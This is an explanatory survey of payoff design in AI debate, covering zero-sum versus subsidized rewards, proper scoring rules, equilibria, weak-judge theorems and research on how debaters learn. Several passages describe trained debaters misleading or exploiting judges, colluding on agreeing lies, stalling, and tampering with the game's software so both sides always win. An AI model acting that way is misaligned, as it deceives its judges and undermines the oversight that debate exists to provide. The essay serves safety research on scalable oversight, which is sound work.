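# Zero-sum and subsidized payoffs in AI debate, and their effect on honesty

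## What debaters are paid for, and what a subsidy changes

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two models argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and each receives a reward that depends on the outcome. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method to address what is now called scalable oversight, the problem of how people can give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are.

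In most versions of debate, one model's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. In other proposals, both models can gain, for example by making a forecast more accurate. The choice matters because training will tend to produce debaters that mislead the judge if misleading is rewarded more than informing.

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, though they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. Each debater tries to maximize its probability of winning. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice says Alaska while Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than consider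 everything for and against the two places. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer.

The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where that holds, a liar will usually lose to an opponent that exposes the lie. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

Some later designs give the players different jobs. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a solver work on a mathematics problem and a critic argue that the solution was wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solver should win. The solver's reward was its share of the votes, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

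### Equilibria and scoring rules

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. In an honest equilibrium, all the players are honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) asks for a debate protocol with this property, so that when both debaters play their best responses, neither could get more reward by answering dishonestly. The existence of an honest equilibrium does not guarantee that training will produce honest debaters. A game can have both honest and dishonest equilibria, just as driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain and driving on the right is one in France, and training may arrive at either kind.

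A dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other players do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Li and colleagues contrast it with prover-estimator debate, introduced in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), in which a prover breaks a claim into sub-claims and an estimator gives each a probability. The estimator can beat any dishonest strategy the prover commits to, but the winning reply can depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues consider dominant strategies much easier to train for.

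Debaters who state probabilities need a rule for scoring them, but the obvious rule, which scores a debater by the probability she gave to whatever happens, rewards exaggeration. In his thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Eric Neyman imagines a forecaster who believes that tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If she reports that sun is certain, her expected score is 0.7.

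A proper scoring rule is a formula under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. Let p be the stated probability that a claim is true, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The two best-known rules are:

- the Brier score, (p − y)², a penalty, so lower is better;
- the logarithmic score, ln p if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) if it is false, where higher is better.

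Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p. Her expected Brier penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report doesn't affect the last term, so she minimizes the expected penalty only by reporting p = q. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a belief of 0.6, for which an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24 and a report of 0.9 has one of 0.33. The expected logarithmic score is also best at p = q, but its penalty for a confident wrong forecast has no upper limit, while a Brier penalty never exceeds 1. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

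Some scoring rules are proper only in a weak sense. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of the zero-one score, which depends only on whether a forecast fell on the right side of one half. A forecaster who believes 0.6 therefore gets the same score for reporting 0.99.

### Three choices in a payoff rule

People often use "zero-sum" to mean several design decisions at once. A designer can make at least three of them separately, in almost any combination.

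Payoffs are zero-sum when the debaters' rewards always add up to the same total, so that one side gains only what the other loses. When payoffs are non-zero-sum, the total depends on what the players do. Subsidized payoffs are non-zero-sum payoffs in which an outside sponsor adds reward, so that both sides can gain by providing information. For example, a logarithmic market maker is a program that trades with forecasters and rewards them for improving its price. The total can also vary without a subsidy. Under the scheme Abram Demski proposes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a debater gains 1 point for a convincing rebuttal and its opponent loses 2, so each convincing rebuttal lowers the total by 1 point.

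In a two-player zero-sum game, each player gets the same expected reward in every Nash equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey (2019) build their analysis on this fact in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. If the total reward can vary, one equilibrium can be better than another for both players, and the one they both prefer need not be the honest one.

Designers must also decide whether to reward debaters according to the judge's verdict or according to ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the judge's opinion. Most debates use the verdict, which rewards persuasion, and rewards truth only so far as truth persuades. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) still lists the exploitation of judges by trained debaters as an open challenge. Proper scoring rules do not remove the problem, because their guarantee assumes that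 the forecaster cannot change the outcome. A debater that is scored on predicting the verdict and also argues before the judge can improve its score by making the verdict more predictable, even if the verdict is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that human judgement on the small question at the end of a debate counts as ground truth.

The size of the reward can also depend on the margin of victory, as it does under a proportional rule but not under a winner-take-all rule. In prover-estimator debate, suppose the estimator assigns a claim a probability of 0.9, the prover objects that this is too high, and the final human check finds the claim false. The prover gains 0.9 and the estimator loses 0.9. If the estimator had said 0.2, the gain and loss would have been only 0.2.

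This last distinction can matter less than it seems to. A reward equal to the share of eight votes has the same expected value as an all-or-nothing reward decided by one vote drawn at random, so averaging only gave Kenton and colleagues a less noisy signal. A majority rule would change the incentive, because five votes of eight would earn as much as all eight, and a debater with a safe majority would gain nothing by winning more votes.

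| Scheme | Total pay | Reward follows | Size of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (Irving and colleagues) | Fixed | Judge's verdict | Winner-take-all |
| Feature debate (Kovařík and Carey) | Fixed | Judge's final belief | Proportional to distance from that belief |
| Solver and critic (Kenton and colleagues) | Fixed, apart from penalties for length and format | Judge's votes | Proportional to vote share |
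| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Fixed | Consistency of the estimator's probabilities, then a human check | Proportional to the estimator's error |
| Rebuttal scheme (*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*) | Varies | Judge's view of each argument | Set amounts, added up over the debate |
| Single-prize forecasting contest | Fixed | Ground truth | Winner-take-all |
| Logarithmic market maker | Varies; a sponsor adds reward | Ground truth, in the standard form | Proportional to improvement in logarithmic score |

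### When extra reward changes behaviour

Adding the same constant to a player's reward in every outcome doesn't change the player's incentives. If two strategies have expected rewards U and V, a bonus of c changes them to U + c and V + c, and the difference between them stays the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking. Giving the winner +1 and the loser −1 is therefore equivalent to giving them 1 and 0, because adding 1 to each reward and halving the result turns the first pair into the second. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own rewards, r and 1 − r, which they call constant-sum and not strictly zero-sum. Subtracting one half from each makes the two rewards sum to zero.

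Giving both debaters ten extra points after every debate, win or lose, doesn't change their incentives. Extra points can change behaviour when they depend on what a debater does. Points for taking part matter if a debater can stay out, and points for conceding matter if a debater can concede. Suppose winning earns 1 and losing earns 0, and let p be a debater's chance of winning if it argues on. If conceding counts as losing, arguing on is worth p and conceding is worth 0, so the debater argues on however bad its case. If conceding earns c instead, the debater concedes whenever p is below c. Since p is the chance of persuading the judge, this reward makes a debater more willing to concede when its answer is false, but also when its answer is true and hard to explain.

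Making a game zero-sum can change how players behave if the term added to make the payoffs sum to zero depends on what they do. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge starts with a guess about some quantity and updates it on facts that the debaters reveal. Each debater's penalty is the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief. If that were the whole rule, both debaters could state the judge's starting guess, reveal only irrelevant facts and finish with a perfect score. This would be a Nash equilibrium, since neither could do better by deviating, but the judge would learn nothing. Kovařík and Carey make the game zero-sum by also adding the opponent's distance to each debater's score. A debater that can move the judge towards the truth then gains by naming a different answer and revealing the facts that support it. A subsidy for moving the judge towards the truth could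 also eliminate the uninformative equilibrium, but somebody would have to know which direction that was.

The sponsor of a human prediction market spends money and needs to limit the possible loss. In machine training, by contrast, reward is a number, and a program can assign a million points as easily as one. A trustworthy signal to base those points on is harder to get. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) states that human labels are expensive, machine labels can be brittle, and the supervisor may be less capable than the system it supervises. Kenton and colleagues add that if ground-truth labels existed for a task, developers would train on them.

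A subsidy that depends on the correct answer is easiest to run when that answer is already known, which is when debate is least needed. Forecasting questions are a middle case because their answers become known later. Basing payments on the judge's opinion removes the need for a known answer, but it can give both debaters a shared interest in the judge being confidently wrong. Zero-sum payoffs don't create this shared interest, because one debater's gain is the other's loss.

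### Two senses of honesty

Researchers use "honesty" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that the winning answer is true. Kovařík and Carey assess debate designs by this standard, asking how far the winner's answer is from the truth when both sides play optimally. Buhl and colleagues also use this sense in their safety argument, defining honesty as outputting correct answers. At other times, researchers mean that a debater says only what it believes. Owain Evans and colleagues made this distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021), calling statements "truthful" if they match the world and "honest" if they match the system's own beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the correct answers.

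When the rules assign sides, a debate can be honest in one sense but not the other. In the experiment that accompanied the 2018 proposal, two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, revealing one pixel per turn to a judge that could not see the rest. Irving and colleagues assigned one program to be honest and the other to lie, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. With six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of images, while the judge alone, seeing six random pixels, was right on 59.4%. The debates were a success judged by the winning answers, but one of the two programs lied in every game because the experiment required it.

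The proposal lets both debaters defend the same answer, and one of its sections is titled "No one is forced to lie". Demski nevertheless writes that because regular debate is zero-sum, one player is always supposed to be dishonest. He concludes that developers who could detect lying inside a model could not penalize it without stalling the training. His argument seems right for debates with assigned sides but wrong for zero-sum payoffs in general, because two debaters who both give the true answer can split a fixed reward evenly.

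Assigned sides are common in practice. Kenton and colleagues cite two earlier training studies that made debaters argue for an incorrect answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues dropped that arrangement, but a milder conflict remains in their set-up. One version of the instructions tells the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic's reward is still 1 − r. If it confirms a correct solution and convinces the judge, its reward is close to zero.

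Arguing for an assigned side may not be dishonest at all. In *Honesty and Its Limits*, Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026) count an act as honest to the extent that it gives the other party reason to trust the agent to cooperate in the purpose of their shared activity. In their poker example, bluffing is deceptive if one treats it as an assertion, but it is not a dishonest way to play, whereas stacking the deck would be. Making the best case for a side the judge knows the debater was assigned seems closer to bluffing, while inventing a quotation seems closer to stacking the deck. The comparison is weaker when the listener does not know which role the model is playing, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues warn that the social roles of AI systems are underspecified.

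Giving honesty the highest reward does not ensure that training will produce it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that reports its beliefs and one that predicts what its evaluators would mark as true can earn identical rewards on every question the evaluators can check, yet give different answers to the rest. In the paper's example, developers ask a weather model whether the sun was shining, but they have readings only for temperature, rainfall and wind.

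## What is proved about debates with one winner and one loser

The case for zero-sum payoffs starts from the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where this holds, Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can and look for details the other has missed. Zero-sum payoffs give each debater a reason to refute the other, because exposing a flaw in the opponent's argument takes reward from the opponent and gives it to the debater who exposed it.

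Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but decided that this would make matters worse. Nobody can define honesty in advance in a way a judge could check, so the judge would end up rewarding statements that sound honest. Two debaters could then earn the full reward by telling lies that agree with each other. Kovařík and Carey describe the same temptation as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me", and expect it to arise if, for example, both debaters earn a reward when both answers seem good.

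### How a weak judge can settle hard questions

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, it can also answer those in NP, which includes puzzles like large sudokus, where checking a filled-in grid is easy even if finding one is hard. With two opposing debaters, and a number of turns that may grow with the length of the question, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve, in any amount of time, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.

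The proof restates any PSPACE problem as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. The answer is yes if Alice has a first move such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second move, and so on, until a quick check at the end comes out in her favour. There may be far too many possible games for anyone to examine. But if both players choose their best moves, the judge only has to see one game and perform the final check, much as a novice at Go can count the score at the end of a game between two experts.

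Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Alice falsely says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many are below 8. If she gives the true figure, four, she is claiming three primes from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half. Alice must then split the three between 8 to 11 and 12 to 15. If she says two and one, Bob points to the first group, which contains only 11. She splits that group into one prime among 8 and 9 and one among 10 and 11, and Bob points to 8 and 9. Alice has to call one of them prime. If she picks 9, the judge finds that 9 is 3 × 3 and Bob wins. This took four halvings, and a trillion numbers would take about forty. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

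At each step, Bob directs the judge to the false half because doing so wins him the debate. If he received as high a payoff for accepting Alice's figure, the judge would have no reason to trust his choices.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with no limit on their computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check. It proves only that, for each problem in PSPACE, somebody could design a suitable judge. A given human judge may not be suitable for the questions people care about. Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy, because they do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

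### What follows from a fixed total

In a zero-sum debate, a player's expected reward is the same in every Nash equilibrium, whatever the judge is like. Kovařík and Carey build on this fact. To prove it, let u be the first debater's expected reward, which the second debater tries to minimize, and let (A, B) and (A′, B′) be two equilibria. Since A is a best reply to B, u(A′, B) ≤ u(A, B). Since B′ is a best reply to A′, u(A′, B′) ≤ u(A′, B). So u(A′, B′) ≤ u(A, B). The same argument with the equilibria exchanged gives the opposite inequality, so the two rewards are equal.

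The debaters therefore have no better equilibrium to move to together, and no deal between them can benefit both. This remains true if they meet many times. When the total payoff can vary, players in repeated games can reward each other for past favours, but Irving and colleagues point out that remembering earlier debates gives no advantage against best play in a zero-sum game. Equilibria are also easier to compute. If a game is small enough to write out as a table and has two players with opposed rewards, an algorithm can find an equilibrium quickly, whereas games with more players belong to a class that researchers believe is harder.

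These guarantees apply to players that want only the game's reward. Two copies of a model that shared some other aim could still cooperate to pursue it instead of maximizing their scores. The guarantees also require the game to run as designed. Irving and colleagues mention that a capable debater could tamper with the software so that both sides win forever, although its opponent could win by reporting the attempt.

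A fixed total payoff doesn't make the judge respond to truth. If a judge always chose the longer answer, the debaters would write long answers, even though the game would still be zero-sum, its equilibria would all have the same value, and the debaters would have nothing to gain by colluding. Irving and colleagues discuss a more realistic worry, belief bias, which is people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be able to refute it only with premises that the judge doubts, even though both debaters know they are true.

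Winner-take-all payoffs can also encourage a losing debater to gamble. A Go player who is behind will start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. A debater who is behind might search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter, but it might also try a lie that will probably fail. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give Alice a score *a* anywhere from −1 to 1 and Bob −*a*. This keeps the game zero-sum and penalizes gambles that lower the average score, but it requires the judge to supply more information than the name of the winner.

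### Kovařík and Carey's model

Kovařík and Carey ask which combinations of question, judge and rules lead to true answers. In the answering phase of their model, two debaters who know the facts choose their answers simultaneously. In the argumentation phase, they take turns arguing, and the judge then allocates the reward. Each debater sees every argument, so once the answers are chosen, the argumentation phase is a zero-sum game with perfect information, like chess, and has a single value. The debaters can work out that value for every pair of answers and choose their answers accordingly. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer is correct whenever both debaters play optimally.

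Most of Kovařík and Carey's results concern feature debates, in which the world is a list of features, such as the pixels of an image, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. Each argument reveals one feature. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features, reasoning that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it. After N arguments from each side, the judge correctly calculates the expected value of the answer given the revealed features, except that it treats them as if nobody had selected them. Each debater's payoff is the distance between its opponent's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

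If the two answers differ, one debater wants to push the judge's belief up and the other wants to push it down. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are those between the belief the judge would reach if the debater pushing up went first and the belief the judge would reach if the other went first. The true value affects the optimal answers only through the features that the debaters can reveal.

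The debate is truth-promoting when the quantity depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help, but this is not guaranteed when the quantity depends on N + 1 features.

For example, suppose a contract is valid only if each of its four clauses is valid. The judge thinks each clause has an even chance, and so starts with a belief of 1/16 that the contract is valid. In fact all four clauses are valid, so the right answer is 1. Each debater gets one argument. The debater pushing the belief up shows that one clause is valid, which raises the belief to 1/8. The other debater reveals something irrelevant, such as the typeface. The judge ends at 1/8 whichever debater goes first, so 1/8 is the only optimal answer. A debater that answers 1 against an opponent that answers 1/8 loses by 7/8, because its answer is 7/8 away from the judge's final belief and its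 opponent's answer matches it.

When each debater makes two arguments, the judge's final belief is 1/4. With three each it is 1/2, and it reaches 1 only with four. If both debaters wanted to inform the judge, two arguments each would be enough to reveal all four clauses. Under zero-sum payoffs, however, one debater benefits from the judge's doubt and uses its turns to present irrelevant facts, so half the debate is wasted.

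Kovařík and Carey call questions like this one unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They get an error of 1, the largest possible, when the judge starts with a different belief and the answer depends on just N + 1 features.

In another example, the question is whether an odd number of features have the value 1. If the judge considers 0 and 1 equally likely for each feature, the judge's belief stays at 1/2 until the debaters have revealed every relevant feature. Unless one debater alone can reveal them all, the only optimal answer is 1/2, which is always 1/2 away from the truth. If the judge instead expects nearly every feature to be 0, each 1 that a debater reveals swings the belief from one extreme to the other. The judge is confident after every argument, and the debater who speaks last wins.

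Debaters can also stall. Kovařík and Carey construct a question with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, which cancel out in the judge's initial estimate. In a world that contains both, the dishonest debater reveals the problem and the judge's estimate drops to 0. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a stronger version, explaining away one such argument takes several turns, and the judge may run out of patience before the honest debater finishes.

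Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting failures by running a debate with the speaking order reversed. If this changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the rewards can stay the same even when the debate is far from the truth, as in the contract example, where the order makes no difference and the answer is wrong by 7/8.

Debates do better when each argument is an independent piece of evidence. Suppose the judge starts with even odds on a claim. Three facts support it, multiplying the odds by 8, 4 and 2, and two facts count against it, dividing the odds by 4 and 2. Someone who knew all five would put the odds at 64 to 8, a probability of 89%. Opposed debaters reveal their strongest evidence first. With one argument each, the judge reaches odds of 8 to 4, or 67%. With two each, the judge reaches 80%, and with three, 89%. Each debate length has one optimal answer,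 and any remaining error comes from evidence that the debaters had no time to present.

Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result for questions where some features matter much more than others. If the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4 and so on, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, then 16 arguments from each side bring the answer to within 1/16 of the truth.

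### Honest debaters with limited computing power

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater has unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The protocols are called "doubly efficient" because the judge also does little work.

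In the simplest debate, the first debater writes out every step of its solution, and the second names a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so a million-step solution needs the same number of human judgements as a hundred-step one.

The first debater's expected reward is the probability that the judge accepts its claim, and the second debater's is one minus that probability. If the claim is true, an honest first debater has an expected reward of at least c, whatever its opponent does. If the claim is false, an honest second debater limits the first debater's expected reward to at most s, so its own is at least 1 − s. When human judgements are perfectly consistent, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins. When human judgements vary at random, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the result with c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. The honest side's expected reward is then at least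 0.6 whether the claim is true or false, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict would increase its advantage.

The example for the random case is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. One step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, but people disagree about what counts as clear. The first debater therefore has to predict what share of people would see a clear flaw in a given study. If it says three quarters and the second debater objects, human raters look at the study. The first debater wins if the share of raters who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

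Under the 2018 protocol, a dishonest debater could choose the outcome of each chance event so that every step looked plausible but the final result was very improbable. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have each debater supply a random number without seeing the other's, and use the fractional part of the sum, which is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is truly random.

The proof for random judgements also requires that small errors in predicting human judgements do not add up to a large change in the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity by a number K, defined so that if no prediction is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². If K stays constant as tasks get longer, so does the number of judgements, but when every step could change the result,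 debate may not reduce that number.

Three other assumptions limit the result. The debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. Human judgement on a single step must count as correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some kinds of step. People must also be able, in principle, to check the solution from start to finish. Without this condition, a dishonest debater can produce an argument that takes exponentially long to refute. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which prover-estimator debate is meant to solve.

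### Opposed persuaders in economics

Economists studied a similar question about lobbyists, litigants and sellers decades earlier. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model the information is verifiable, so a party can withhold a fact but cannot invent one.

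Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary. If a buyer knows which facts a seller could report and what the seller wants, the buyer can assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out. The seller then does better to report every fact that is not the worst possible. A decision-maker who lacks this knowledge or doesn't reason this way is easier to mislead, and competition is not in general enough to help. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or remove the need for a sophisticated decision-maker.

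This last finding is the closest economic counterpart to the argument for zero-sum debate. Kovařík and Carey's judge is unsophisticated in this way because it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to reveal, yet opposed debaters still lead it to the truth if they have enough turns. In the contract example, a more suspicious judge would do better, because it would notice that the debater pushing down had never shown a clause to be invalid and would conclude that the debater had none to show.

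Opposition helps less when revealing information lowers an informant's payoff. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that a decision-maker can then be worse off with an additional informant. Each informant expects the other's information to correct the decision-maker's mistakes, and so has less reason to disclose its own. If hiding or falsifying information lowers the payoff instead, informants encourage each other to reveal more. A debate with few turns resembles the first case, because every fact a debater reveals uses up a turn.

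Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica (2017) studied persuaders who do not know the facts in advance and choose what to investigate, with the results open to everyone. When two persuaders have exactly opposed interests, full disclosure is the only equilibrium under fairly mild conditions. For example, suppose a decision-maker will approve a project if its chance of success is above 0.5, and currently puts that chance at 0.3. The project's supporter is losing, so it gains from an investigation that is equally likely to move the estimate to 0 or to 0.6. If the estimate reaches 0.6, the opponent is losing and wants to investigate further. One of them always wants more information until the matter is certain.

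The argument holds only if the decision-maker updates correctly and each persuader can add to whatever the other has revealed. It also depends on how the reward varies with the decision-maker's estimate. Suppose the supporter's reward equals that estimate and the opponent's equals one minus it. No investigation then changes either side's expected reward, because the possible new estimates average out to the old one, so revealing nothing is an equilibrium. A proportional reward, which discourages gambling in debate, can therefore also remove the incentive to investigate. This matters less when the debaters already know the answer, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

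Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason to pay opposed advocates according to the decision even when nobody can pay for information directly. In their model, finding evidence takes effort, and evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other, leaving the status quo in place. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides therefore brings about the same decision as one who did no work, so pay based on the decision would be the same for both. Using two advocates avoids this problem because each has a reason to search for evidence that moves the decision its own way. However, an advocate who finds evidence for the other side would rather hide it. The argument concerns effort, so it applies to debate mainly where finding a flaw takes work that a single model would not otherwise do.

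### Debaters that must learn what the judge accepts

All the debate theorems so far assume that the debaters know how the judge will respond, but in training they have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models this process. In each round, a question arrives, a proposer gives a yes-or-no answer, the proposer and a responder exchange arguments, and the judge announces a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count how often the proposer's answer is wrong.

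The analysis begins with debaters that minimize the number of rounds they would lose against the strongest possible opponent. This goal doesn't favor any responder strategy over another, because a perfect proposer wins every round against all of them. In one example, the judge's verdict is correct if the proposer picks the decisive one of two arguments, and otherwise copies whatever the responder says. The worst-case goal allows the responder to always agree with the proposer. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the wrong argument, which happens a quarter of the time, then wins every round and gets no feedback that its answer is wrong.

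Lechner and colleagues fix this by scoring the responder on regret, which excludes rounds where no reply could have won. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. In the same example, a responder that contradicts the proposer whenever it can has zero regret, and the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

Even with regret as the goal, opposed debaters can do badly where cooperating ones do well. The example that Lechner and colleagues use has two kinds of question:

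- One special question has an unknown answer, 0 or 1. The judge always gives the correct verdict on it, whatever the debaters argue.
- The other questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the correct answer to each is 0. For each one, the proposer must choose between two arguments, and only one of them is sound. If it chooses the sound argument, the judge says 0. If it chooses the other, the responder can make the judge say 1.

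Cooperating debaters answer 0 to every numbered question. They guess the first time the special question comes up and learn the answer from the verdict, so they make at most one mistake.

Opposed debaters that minimize their worst-case regret can still give many wrong answers. If every round brings a new numbered question, the proposer can only guess which argument is sound, and a responder that attacks whenever possible beats it half the time. Every proposer strategy therefore has a worst-case regret of at least T/2 over T rounds. A proposer that answers 0 to numbered questions and guesses afresh each time the special question appears has a worst-case regret of T/2, so it is optimal by this standard. But if the special question comes up in every round, this proposer gives about T/2 wrong answers.

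This result is weaker than Lechner and colleagues' description of it as a case where learning is impossible for opposed debaters. Their proof gives one optimal pair that fails, but other optimal pairs succeed. A proposer that remembered the verdict on the special question would have the same worst-case regret and would give at most one wrong answer to it. It would also earn more, because every wrong answer to that question loses the round, so a model trained on its actual rewards would have a clear incentive to remember. The weakness comes from using worst-case regret as the only standard, and it isn't clear that ordinary training has the same weakness.

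Lechner and colleagues also give the cooperating debaters an advantage by assuming that they want to minimize wrong answers. Irving and colleagues proposed opposed rewards because they had no way to give models that goal. A developer in Lechner and colleagues' setting could not reward it directly either, because nobody reveals the correct answers during training. The theorem still shows that making debaters opponents can be a poor way to explore a judge's standards when the debaters already want to learn the truth.

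The results on judge errors apply even to those debaters. In one example, there is a single question and 40 possible arguments. Either the answer is 0 and no argument will make the judge say 1, or the answer is 1 and exactly one of the 40 will. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they can test all 40 in 20 rounds. If they alternate their answers between 0 and 1 during those rounds, they make 10 mistakes before they know the truth.

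If the judge can err in five rounds, an opponent of the debaters can arrange for the errors to fall on the first five occasions when the judge should have said 1. The debaters then have to try each argument six times before ruling it out. That takes 120 rounds, and alternating answers would be wrong in 60 of them. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy can get the average number of mistakes much below 50 in this case. In general, if the debaters would make d mistakes with a reliable judge, then k errors by the judge can force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A randomized strategy makes at most 16kd mistakes on average, so the judge's errors can't force the number to grow faster than that.

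Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary learning from labelled examples, where k of them cause roughly k mistakes plus terms that grow more slowly. Over a long run, the learner's error rate therefore approaches the error rate of the labels. In debate, the debaters' error rate may stay well above the judge's. Lechner and colleagues give a case where the judge is wrong in a third of rounds and the debaters can learn nothing. In the other two thirds, the verdict matches the truth for three of the four possible pairs of arguments, and the debaters don't know which pair is the exception. The verdict is therefore correct with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, the same as a coin flip, and the debaters' answers are wrong half the time.

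## The dispute over rewarding concession

A debater that earns reward only by winning has no reason to admit that it is wrong. In 2020, three AI safety researchers disagreed in online posts and comments about whether to change the payoffs to encourage concession. Vojtěch Kovařík, co-author of the feature-debate model, argued that the debaters' rewards must be fully opposed. Abram Demski proposed that a refuted debater should lose more than its opponent gains, so that it would rather concede than keep arguing. Rohin Shah objected that this would give dishonest debaters new ways to succeed, and Demski came to agree with much of the criticism. The exchange contains no experiments, and its proofs are informal.

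### Kovařík's case for opposed rewards

In *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, posted in July 2020, Kovařík treats debate as a way to help a person find flaws in an AI system's answers. A second copy of the system looks for flaws that the person could confirm but would not have found alone. Whenever it seems to have found one, it takes the first copy's reward. The first copy may reply, since some apparent flaws are not real.

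Kovařík then considers two changes that would probably improve discussions between people. One penalizes both sides if the debate is inconclusive, and the other rewards both sides if each proposes a good solution. Kovařík expects such changes to break debate as a safety method.

In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's answer, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the debater starts from even odds, so silence has an expected reward of 0. Suppose also that if the debater points out the flaw and the judge is not confused, it wins 55% of the time. If confusion leads to a draw worth 0, pointing out the flaw has an expected reward of 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09, so the debater speaks. If both debaters lose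 when the judge is confused, the expected reward falls to 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater stays silent.

The result depends on the numbers, since the debater would still be willing to speak under any joint penalty below 0.9. The penalty also discourages a losing debater from confusing the judge on purpose, a benefit the example leaves out.

Rewarding both debaters for good solutions encourages the mutual silence that Kovařík and Carey describe, because a debater whose own answer looks good gains nothing by attacking the other. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *When does debate help a weak judge* that they tried a format in which two models each proposed an answer, but abandoned it after realizing that models judged only on their own final answers have no incentive to engage with each other.

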